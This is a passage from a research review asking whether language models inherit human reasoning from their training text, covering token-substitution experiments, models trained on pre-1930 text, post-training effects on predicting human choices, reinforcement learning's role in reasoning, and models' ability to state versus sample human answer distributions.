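Retraining is feasible if it starts from a partly trained model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) noticed that the base model Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78% when its answers had to start with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". They suspected this was because "Okay" opens 83% of the worked solutions in one part of the training data.

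To check, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in 10 billion tokens of text and repeated a late phase of pretraining. Without the edit, a model forced to begin with "Chicken" solved 2.4% of the problems and once made up a new problem about chicken nuggets. With the edit, it solved 37.2%, almost as many as with "Okay" (38.3%). "Okay" probably still worked because the model had learned its effect in an earlier phase. When they also put "Okay" in front of questions instead of solutions, the model responded to it by writing more questions, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

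They did the same with an instruction. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the text raised accuracy after the instruction "Think duck duck goose" from 6% to 17%. "Think step by step" reached 15% in the edited model. A person who had never heard either phrase could at least guess what "step by step" means, but the model seems to depend on the words that usually appear around a phrase.

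The opening word also affected how the model reasoned. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of answers that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". The model's internal representations of the "Okay" answers became more similar to those of worked solutions full of second thoughts, while its representations of the "To" answers became more similar to those of textbook-style mathematics. This fits the idea that a model writes like whatever kind of author the context suggests.

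These experiments are stronger than anything based on influence scores, because Wang and colleagues changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But their changes affected when the model reasons, not how it reasons. To test inheritance, they would need to edit the reasoning steps in the training text, for example by making more of the writers cancel percentages.

Other models wrote the worked solutions, so Olmo's base model learned part of its reasoning from synthetic text before any post-training. Finding a pattern in a base model used to be decent evidence that the pattern came from human text. For recent models it no longer is, unless the developers publish their data and someone checks it.

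### Text that ends in 1913 or 1930

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a certain year, mostly to study history or to test forecasts without giving away the outcome. These models are also well suited to separating inheritance from recall. Text from before 1930, for example, doesn't describe language models or behavioural economics, because neither existed yet. The table lists four such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built talkie, and a group from Waterloo, Oxford and other universities built TypewriterLM.

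| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from before 1931 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens of books from 1880 to 1914 |

Prospect theory dates from 1979, Wason's card puzzle from the 1960s and the snow-shovel question from 1986. If a model trained only on text up to 1930 turns down a coin toss to win $6 or lose $5, it can't be repeating the results of those experiments. Older text does contain some related theory. Adam Smith wrote in a 1759 book of moral philosophy that people suffer more from a fall in fortune than they enjoy a rise, but this was a remark and not an experimental result.

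*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) also describes a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation that was trained on web pages instead. Unlike OLMo and T5, these two base models differ only in their training text. The twin scores higher on knowledge questions, but about half of the gap disappears when questions that would have made no sense in 1930 are left out. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. So a model doesn't need the modern web to handle numbers, but that could be because older writers also did arithmetic or because each problem has only one right answer.

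Levine and colleagues gave talkie programming tasks, with a few examples to learn from. It could write single lines or make small changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Nobody in its training text had programmed a digital computer, so it can't have copied the solution, though it may well have learned the idea of undoing an addition from that text.

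The published evaluations of talkie and TypewriterLM test knowledge, language and whether the models stay within their cutoff dates, but not biases in choice. Giving talkie and its twin the same coin-toss and price problems would take little work. If both wrongly cancel the percentages in the coat problem, modern research on the mistake can't be the reason. If only the twin makes the mistake, that research might be the reason.

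Leakage of later text into the training data is one of several things that could spoil such a test. Old books come with modern introductions and library stamps, and talkie has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) checks for leakage by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events with known dates. The same method could check for leaked accounts of loss aversion.

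Another problem is that these models are weak. On a hard science test with mostly four options per question, TypewriterLM answers 27.9% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and talkie answers 35.6%. A model this weak may fail at a price problem without making any recognisable mistake. Poorly scanned training text is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that models learn 30% as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions as from human ones, and that simple cleaning raises this to 70%.

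The base versions of these models are a better choice than the chat versions, because Claude was involved in post-training the chat versions. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists after post-training. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed almost no words in an answer that weren't in a source from before 1913, but Claude wrote some of the questions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that even the small GPT-1914 was much better at period style than a present-day model, though it was less coherent.

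The training texts also differ in who wrote them. Books make up more than 99% of TypewriterLM's text, and far fewer people wrote books in 1900 than post online today. If a 1913 model reasons differently from a modern one, the century may matter less than the lack of text written by shoppers, tenants and students.

For newer findings, a cutoff in the recent past is enough. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish text, reviews several series of models with successive cutoffs. One of these, ChronoGPT, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Suppose that psychologists first described some bias in 2010. The bias should appear or grow in the versions after 2010 if models recall it from the literature, but it should be present in every version if they inherit it from ordinary writing. Comparing all 26 versions would be a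 more convincing test than Gürdal and Torul's comparison of two models at their cutoffs.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a far more ambitious use of a cutoff, which is to test whether a model that knows only what was known in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would test how far a model's reasoning can go more than where that reasoning came from. Success would show that a model can reach conclusions that nobody in its training text had reached. It wouldn't refute the inheritance hypothesis, because Einstein had also learned from what others wrote before 1911, and a model might combine inherited steps in a new way. Failure wouldn't support the hypothesis either, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover the theory.

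### The language of the prompt

Changing the language of a prompt is a natural experiment that is much easier to run. The model stays the same, so differences in architecture or training can't explain a difference between its Korean and English answers. If a model reproduces the reasoning of the people who wrote its training text in the prompt's language, its Korean answers should be closer to those of Korean speakers, and its English answers to those of English speakers.

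Horton and colleagues found that the political pattern persisted when they translated the snow-shovel question. But they pooled the ten languages and had no human answers for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether answers in each language reflect a different sense of fairness.

Differences between languages may also be small. When Ruis and colleagues searched for the documents behind factual answers in English, they often found the answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. If a model can use a Portuguese page to answer an English question, a Korean prompt will not confine it to what Koreans wrote. Similar answers in two languages could therefore still be inherited from a mixture of both. Different answers would be more informative, but they could come from a clumsy translation or from the model's weaker command of one language, which might cause more mistakes of every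 kind.

Models trained on a single language would avoid the mixing. The Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained from scratch on text from before 1918, are a start, but comparing them with an English model of the same period would require the same architecture and similar proportions of books and newspapers. If both made the same mistakes about prices, that would suggest the cause was either something Polish and English writers had in common or something in the arithmetic itself. Distinguishing between these explanations would again require editing the training text.

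## How post-training changes the patterns

If a model learns human reasoning patterns from human text, its base version should show them most clearly. Experiments that swapped instruction data between models suggested that many biases start in pretraining. Post-training then favours some answers, which may not be the ones people usually give. One way to see what post-training changes is to compare how well the base and post-trained versions of a model predict what people did.

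### Choices in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues did this for their 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, using 10,050 choices people had made in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller sends messages about a product's quality to a buyer over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can deal with someone else instead. In matrix games, both players pick one of two options, and a table gives the payoffs for each combination. People played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game. All the opponents were language models, though no participant knew this for certain.

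To get a model's prediction, the researchers gave it the rules, the game so far and the start of an answer that stops just before the decision. They ran the model once on this text, without generating a response, and read off the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If "accept" has a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over irrelevant tokens, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The researchers then compared the two models in each pair by how well their predictions correlated with people's choices.

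| Choices to predict | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Over the four repeated games, base models won 213 comparisons against their post-trained versions and lost 22, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. Prompt format explains part of this gap. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both versions received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained versions, which won only 3 of 108 comparisons on that prompt.

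The 120 pairs could have given 480 comparisons, but only 235 counted. In the others, at least one model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or neither model's predictions correlated with people's choices above 0.3. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235, so the results are far from independent, and the published p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ means little. Still, the base models did better in most comparisons within each of the seven largest families.

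The result reversed when there was no history. Post-trained models did better on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, on 1,001 choices between lotteries, and in the first round of bargaining. Their leads in the first rounds of persuasion and negotiation were small enough to be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues explain both results by a pull towards normative answers. Developers reward answers that raters approve of, while people in a long game bluff and take revenge. In theory, training on such rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, leads to

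p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the base model's probability of answer x, r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model puts 30% on a player rejecting a decent offer out of spite, and r/β is 1.5 higher for acceptance. The probability of acceptance becomes 0.7e^1.5/(0.7e^1.5 + 0.3), or 91%, and spiteful rejection falls to 9%. In a one-shot game there is nothing to avenge, and people behave more as the textbook says. Their choices in those games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

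"Normative" can mean either what raters approve of or what game theory prescribes. Raters presumably like cooperation, but the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so the explanation would fit a post-trained model whether it predicted cooperation or defection. A sharper test would use games in which the approved answer and the equilibrium differ, and check which of them post-training moves a model towards.

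Another possible explanation is that base models are just better at continuing a pattern. After the first round, the prompt contains the person's earlier choices, and someone who has cooperated three times will probably cooperate again. This can't fully explain the result, because in bargaining an acceptance ends the game, so everyone still playing has rejected every offer so far. But the offers people made earlier also provide information about them. Shapira and colleagues leave open which part of the history matters, and comparing the models with a predictor that repeats the last choice would be a simple first check.

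### Twenty-six million responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea far beyond games. It uses Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people press one key if a word exists ("seaplane") and another if it doesn't ("bunkpunk"). A model reads the transcript up to each response, and its score is the average negative log-likelihood it assigns to the person's actual responses. The main comparison covers Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models of several sizes.

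The base version scored slightly better in nearly every comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the drop after post-training with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that developers had extended to handle images. By a common rule of thumb, even 0.2 is a small effect. If scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.14 means that a random score from the reasoning model would be worse than a random one from its base model about 54% of the time.

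However, the gap is growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people with each generation. One would expect this if better prediction of text brings better prediction of people, as the simulator view holds, and developers then train away more of that ability each time. The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning.

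Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why post-trained models score worse at predicting people's choices. A post-trained model often puts nearly all its probability on one answer, which sharply lowers its log-likelihood whenever a person chooses another. But if that were the only change, the model's most probable answer would match people's choices at least as often as before post-training. Binz and colleagues found that it matched them less often.

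They found the loss in every type of experiment, which seems to conflict with the lottery results in the table, where post-trained models did better. One difference is that a Psych-201 transcript includes the person's earlier responses, whereas Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery on its own. The studies also used different scores, and overconfidence hurts log-likelihood more than correlation. If the history explains the conflict, base models are particularly good at inferring from a record what sort of person produced it. They would have learned this skill from text, but it isn't quite the same as reasoning the way people generally do.

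This might also explain why persona prompts hardly helped. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 and was no larger in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. Once a model has seen dozens of a person's responses, knowing their age may barely improve its predictions. Personas could still shift a model's answers towards those of a group, but there is no sign here that they help it predict an individual's responses.

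Further training can also make a model more human-like. Researchers trained Centaur on an earlier, smaller version of this dataset, and its predictions of people's behavior in new experiments improved by 0.28 on average, about twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, right or wrong, so the training target seems to matter more than additional training itself.

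### Human-like concepts

Instruction tuning makes models more human-like on one measure. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a banjo or a car is more like a lion. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 concepts. An algorithm then used each model's answers to map the concepts in 30 dimensions, placing those rated similar close together.

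The researchers had a human map too, based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. They rotated and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain)/(total variation in the human map)

Instruction tuning predicted a high R² better than any other factor examined, including model size and the amount of training data. A few models have public versions from each stage of post-training. In those models, training on worked examples and preference training raised the match with people, while reinforcement learning on checkable problems had little effect.

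This is compatible with the Psych-201 result because the human map is an average over thousands of people. Suppose 70% of people say a lion is more like a car (an invented figure). A model that always answers "car" helps produce an accurate map, since the map records only which concepts people usually put together. In Psych-201, the same model would score very poorly on the other 30% of answers. Post-training could therefore move a model closer to the typical human answer but further from the spread of human answers.

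A model can also share people's concepts without making the same choices. An accountant and a hurried shopper agree on what a discount is, but only the shopper assumes that a price increase and a discount of the same percentage cancel out.

Some of the improvement may come from better instruction-following rather than from changes in the models' concepts. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it may answer the similarity questions inconsistently, which would make the map built from its answers less precise. In line with this, the models' match with people correlated at 0.68 with a benchmark of instruction-following. But the study compares models that differ in many ways besides instruction tuning, and Studdiford and colleagues say that their evidence is only correlational.

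### Reasoning models and conversational models

The kind of post-training matters as well. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a guaranteed 3,500. The gamble's expected payoff is 4,000, so someone who only maximises expected payoff would take it.

The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like a payoff maximiser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. The paper calls the second group conversational models and describes them as slightly more human-like.

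The highest correlation between any of the leading models and people was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Turning gains into losses, or swapping the order of the options, changed the conversational models' choices a lot but people's much less, so in this respect people resembled the reasoning models. Much of the apparent irrationality in conversational models is therefore not found in people.

The title refers to the description–history gap, the difference between the choices a model makes when it reads the probabilities and those it makes when it sees only a list of past payoffs. In the example above, the list for the gamble might have 20 entries, most of them 5,000 and the rest 0. When conversational models saw lists, their choices changed considerably and became more like people's. The leading reasoning models' choices changed less, although the gap was large for most of the smaller open-weight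 models, including the reasoning ones.

Some gap is reasonable. A list of twenty draws, each with an 80% chance of success, has 16 successes on average, but about 9% of such lists have 13 or fewer. The average payoff in those lists is at most 3,250, so a careful reader who saw only one of them would choose the certain 3,500. A gap is evidence of poor reasoning only when the choice doesn't fit the list either.

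Comparing matched versions of the same open-weight model allows a closer look at the cause. Qwen2.5-7B has a conversational and a mathematical version, and Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each have a conversational and a "thinking" version. In all three pairs, the version with more training in mathematical reasoning was much closer to a payoff maximiser. It was usually a little less like people, though Olmo's thinking version was slightly more like them.

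The developers of Olmo also published the models from each stage of post-training. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the two Olmo versions already differed after the first stage, which trains on worked examples. Later preference training and reinforcement learning made no systematic difference. With lists of payoffs, the results were less consistent. The paper fits a parameter, capped at 1,000, for how firmly a model picks the better option. For gains, the smaller thinking model's value rose from 22 to the cap during preference training.

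So reinforcement learning may not be what makes reasoning models rational about gambles, since training on worked examples can have the same effect. If people wrote those examples, the model still inherits the pattern from human text. But developers often take them from other reasoning models, in which case the pattern comes indirectly from the reinforcement learning used to train those models.

Alternatively, training may not have changed the models' attitude to risk. A thinking model can calculate 0.8 × 5,000 before it answers, while a conversational model has to respond at once. The researchers found that asking for a mathematical explanation often led to less rational choices than asking for a one-sentence explanation. But the prompt asked for the choice plus an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Asking the conversational versions to calculate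 first would test this. The evidence also comes from only three basic pairs of gambles, with variations.

### Selecting patterns or inventing them

The inheritance hypothesis is harder to assess for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning might only make a base model's better habits more frequent, and those habits could come from human text. Or it might create ways of reasoning that the base model never had.

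DeepSeek-R1-Zero seemed to be a case of invention. As *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without any worked examples. The model made 16 attempts at each question and earned a reward for a correct final answer in the required format. Each attempt then received a score relative to the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards)/(their standard deviation)

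If 4 of the 16 attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the successful ones score 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and that of the others less probable. Accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches.

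The paper suggests that human-defined reasoning patterns may hold models back. Yet partway through some algebra, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The reward did not require this wording, which most likely came from text written by people, or by models that had learned from people.

Under this formula, if all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only what the model already produces occasionally, which makes it difficult for the model to invent new patterns.

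#### Many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much already turns up. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 92%

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's successful solutions to 25 very hard school-level problems, they found at least one that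 was sound throughout for 24 of the problems.

They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. The average probability per token was high, so they concluded that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning paths. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add some.

That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from two problems and can easily hide the few tokens that matter. Suppose the base model gives 960 of a solution's 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.95 each, and the other 40, which decide where the argument goes, a probability of 0.2 each. Its perplexity, the usual measure of surprise, is then only 1.12, where 1 would be perfect prediction. But the chance of making all 40 decisions the same way is about 10⁻²⁸. The model could still succeed, since other decisions might also lead to the answer.

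Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a small share of tokens accounted for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is nine tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced a third of the gain by itself, much as "Okay" had worked for Olmo.

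In one sense this favours selection, since the base model wrote 96% of each solution. But training can't simply have sharpened the base model's existing preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested that by sampling from the fourth power of the base model's probabilities, which turns a 60:40 preference into about 84:16. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later tokens either. The trained model contributes the choice of which move to make at certain points, where the base model often gives a different move a higher probability.

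#### New shortcuts from old steps

It is easier to tell whether reinforcement learning has produced something new when everything in the training data is known. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". To reduce "bae" to a single letter, the model uses the first rule to get "bc" and the second to get "a". The hard puzzles needed more steps than the model had room to write.

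Training rewarded the model only for reaching the right letter. At first, reinforcement learning improved the model's use of the rules it knew. Later, the model began going directly from "bae" to "a", a valid shortcut that never appeared as a step in its training data, and it reused such shortcuts on other puzzles. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model reliably solved such puzzles within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar when they trained a Qwen model to simplify logic circuits.

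If a base model produces a solution once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will fail 1,024 times in a row about 90% of the time, so a thousand failures don't prove that the solution is absent from the model. The model assigns some probability to every possible text, so saying that a solution is "already in the base model" means little without specifying how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem for astronomically large numbers of attempts.

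Totals can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell. The same training run may well add some reasoning and lose more.

Even the shortcuts in the letter puzzles consist of steps from the training data, and whether they appeared depended on how pretraining had arranged those steps. People who have solved many equations also stop writing out every line. A new combination of inherited steps is consistent with the inheritance hypothesis, but it means a model's reasoning can go beyond what any one writer put down.

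#### Habits from text

The most direct evidence that the habits come from text is a comparison of two model families. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen and a Llama model of the same size identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game where players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first, but Qwen improved to about 60% and Llama to only 30%.

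Before this training, Qwen already used four habits of good human problem solvers more often than Llama did: checking results, abandoning approaches that fail, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right answers, but placeholder text of the same length didn't help.

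Gandhi and colleagues then changed the training text. They selected one set of mathematical web pages that contained the four habits and another that hardly did, and trained a copy of Llama further on 8.3 million tokens from each. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with habits such as checking and backtracking matched Qwen, while the other improved little. This is close to the experiment needed to test the inheritance hypothesis, because the format and the amount of mathematics were the same and only the reasoning differed. However, a Qwen model had rewritten all the pages, so some of the habits may have come from Qwen rather than the original text. The habits are also useful ones, and nobody has shown in this way that a model picks up a common mistake.

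If reinforcement learning mostly selects among patterns learned from human text, a model can become less like people in general while still using human methods. In the coat example, a base model that matches its training text will be wrong 30% of the time. Rewards for correct answers might cut that to 2%, which would make the model worse at predicting the public's answers but not a careful accountant's. A lower score on Psych-201 therefore doesn't mean that a model has stopped reasoning in human steps.

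### New mathematics

Language models can do more than recall what they have read. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and whose solutions were in no training text. It is less clear whether they used human methods. A mathematician and a model can prove the same theorem in quite different ways, as two mathematicians can. A new proof may also combine known steps, as the shortcuts in the letter puzzles did, in which case the steps could still come from the training text even though the result is new.

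## What models say about human reasoning and about their own

People often say that a language model only describes its training distribution, meaning the probabilities of different texts and continuations in its training data. This claim can mean three things, each with different consequences for the inheritance hypothesis. In the ultimatum game, for example, a stranger has $10 and offers you $2, and if you refuse, neither of you gets anything.

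- Researchers might ask a model 100 times whether it accepts. If half of the people who face such an offer in its training text refuse it, and the model refuses 50 times, its answers are samples from the distribution.
- They might ask what share of people would refuse. "About half" is a report about people, and the model could have learned it from a textbook.
- They might ask the model why it refused. "The offer was insulting" is an explanation that people give, and the model may produce it because such words often follow a refusal in human text.

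A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. DeepSeek-R1, for example, described people's usual offers in this game but made far lower offers itself. Sampling tests the inheritance hypothesis most directly because it measures the model's own answers. A correct report about people shows that the model has learned about them, as an economist has, and an explanation in human words shows that it has learned how people explain themselves.

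### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Models are better at stating what people think than at answering in the same proportions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country would answer survey questions or rate books. They compared each model's distribution with the group's real one using the total variation distance:

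TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose answer i, and qᵢ is the share the model gives it. If half of people refuse the $2 and a model gives refusal a 60% share, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If the model refuses every time, the distance is 0.5.

Meister and colleagues obtained the models' distributions in three ways: from percentages the models wrote down, from a string of 30 simulated answers such as "ABBBAAB", and from next-token probabilities. The table shows the average distances, where lower is better.

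| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Treating all answers as equally likely gives a distance of 0.363, and the next-token probabilities, which determine what a model answers, did worse than that. For GPT-4 this was mostly due to overconfidence, since flattening the probabilities reduced the distance to 0.273, but the same adjustment hardly helped Llama 3 70B.

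The strings of answers did only somewhat worse than the percentages, and some of the difference is due to chance. Thirty answers drawn from the human distribution itself would be 0.115 away from it on average. If this error combines with the error in GPT-4's percentages (0.229) as independent errors usually do, the expected distance for its strings is √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.256. Chance would then account for about half of the gap between 0.229 and the observed 0.278. For Claude Opus, it would account for little more than a quarter of the gap.

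The gap is much larger when each answer comes from a separate request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 78% of the time. They then had it answer 100 opinion questions from American surveys as 100 different people, with a realistic mix of ages, incomes and party loyalties. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real results, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o gave percentages in a single request.

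Jang and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o can give the 70:30 distribution correctly, but this is weak evidence because the prompt contains those numbers. The survey results are better evidence, though the model may partly recall published figures.

Post-training seems to cause much of the problem. The base versions of a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model had average distances of 0.19 to 0.20 from five target distributions, while their instruction-tuned versions had average distances of 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.442. Further pretraining on code did not cause a similar increase in Qwen. A chatbot that refuses the $2 every time may therefore come from a base model that refused it about as often as people do, so asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly is a poor way to find out what it learned in pretraining.

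Models may also retain some of the split in human answers. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the questions, GPT-4o's pooled answers came closer to the survey results, at 0.36. In two open-weight models, the pooled answers also moved towards the percentages each model had stated. Models thus appear to use some of the same knowledge when they answer questions and when they state percentages.

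One suspected cause of the narrowing is the taste of the people who rate answers. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* reports on an analysis in which raters consistently preferred familiar, typical responses. A short calculation shows what that could do. Suppose that the reward for an answer x is α log p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the base model's probability and α is the strength of this preference. The formula for reward training from the previous section then becomes

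p(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + α/β)

With α/β = 2, a base model's rate of refusing the offer rises from 70% to 93%, even if no rater has an opinion about unfair offers. But Mistral's instruction-tuned version also gave a narrower range of answers, and its developers describe no training on ratings, so raters can't be the only cause.

The sentence mentioned in the title of VentureBeat's *Researchers find adding this one simple sentence to prompts makes AI models* asks for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. The article describes substantial gains in variety for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well or better. The technique also changes the question, because a model that lists possible replies to the $2 offer with their probabilities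 is no longer deciding whether to accept. It is closer to reporting what people might do, which models were already good at.

### Typical answers and ideal answers

Samples can also lean consistently in one direction. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's answers mix what is typical with what is ideal. In their cleanest experiment, the prompt lists how many hours 100 people spend on an invented hobby called glubbing, 45 on average, and gives each person a grade. The model's first number tended to be higher when the best grades went to the people who glub the most than when they went to those who glub the least. *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), an earlier version of the study, adds that GPT-4 reported the average accurately whichever way the grades went. The model could therefore report one distribution while sampling from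 another, and training text about glubbing can't explain the difference because the hobby is invented.

In earlier psychological experiments, the numbers that came to people's minds were a similar mixture of what is common and what is good, so models could have picked up their lean towards the ideal from people. However, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), which summarizes the final study's results on 15 models and 500 concepts, reports that this lean grows with model size and instruction tuning. Post-training probably adds to it, and the models' ideals often differ from people's.

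The earlier version's evidence on real quantities is weak. GPT-4 gave an average, an ideal and a first number for 36 quantities. With randomness switched off, it put average television viewing at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2, and its first number was 2.5. In the main run, 24 of the 36 first numbers were on the ideal side of the average. But 32 of the 36 were between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day, which GPT-4 put at 2,400 on average. It seems to have given a small number whatever the question. Most of the ideals were below the averages, and many were zero, so small numbers would often count as leaning towards the ideal.

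### Expecting people to be rational

Models' reports about people can also be consistently wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that has the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated with it at 0.48.

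Such predictions may look too rational even if the model doesn't assume that everyone is rational. If 65% of people take the better gamble, the best guess about any one person is that they take it, and a model could make this guess every time. Liu and colleagues partly rule out this explanation, because they also asked models what proportion of people would choose each option and got similar results.

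The effect depends on step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the correlation with expected value was only 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for GPT-4 Turbo, both lower than for people. GPT-4o's predictions were also less rational, and closer to what people had actually chosen, when the prompt asked about monkeys.

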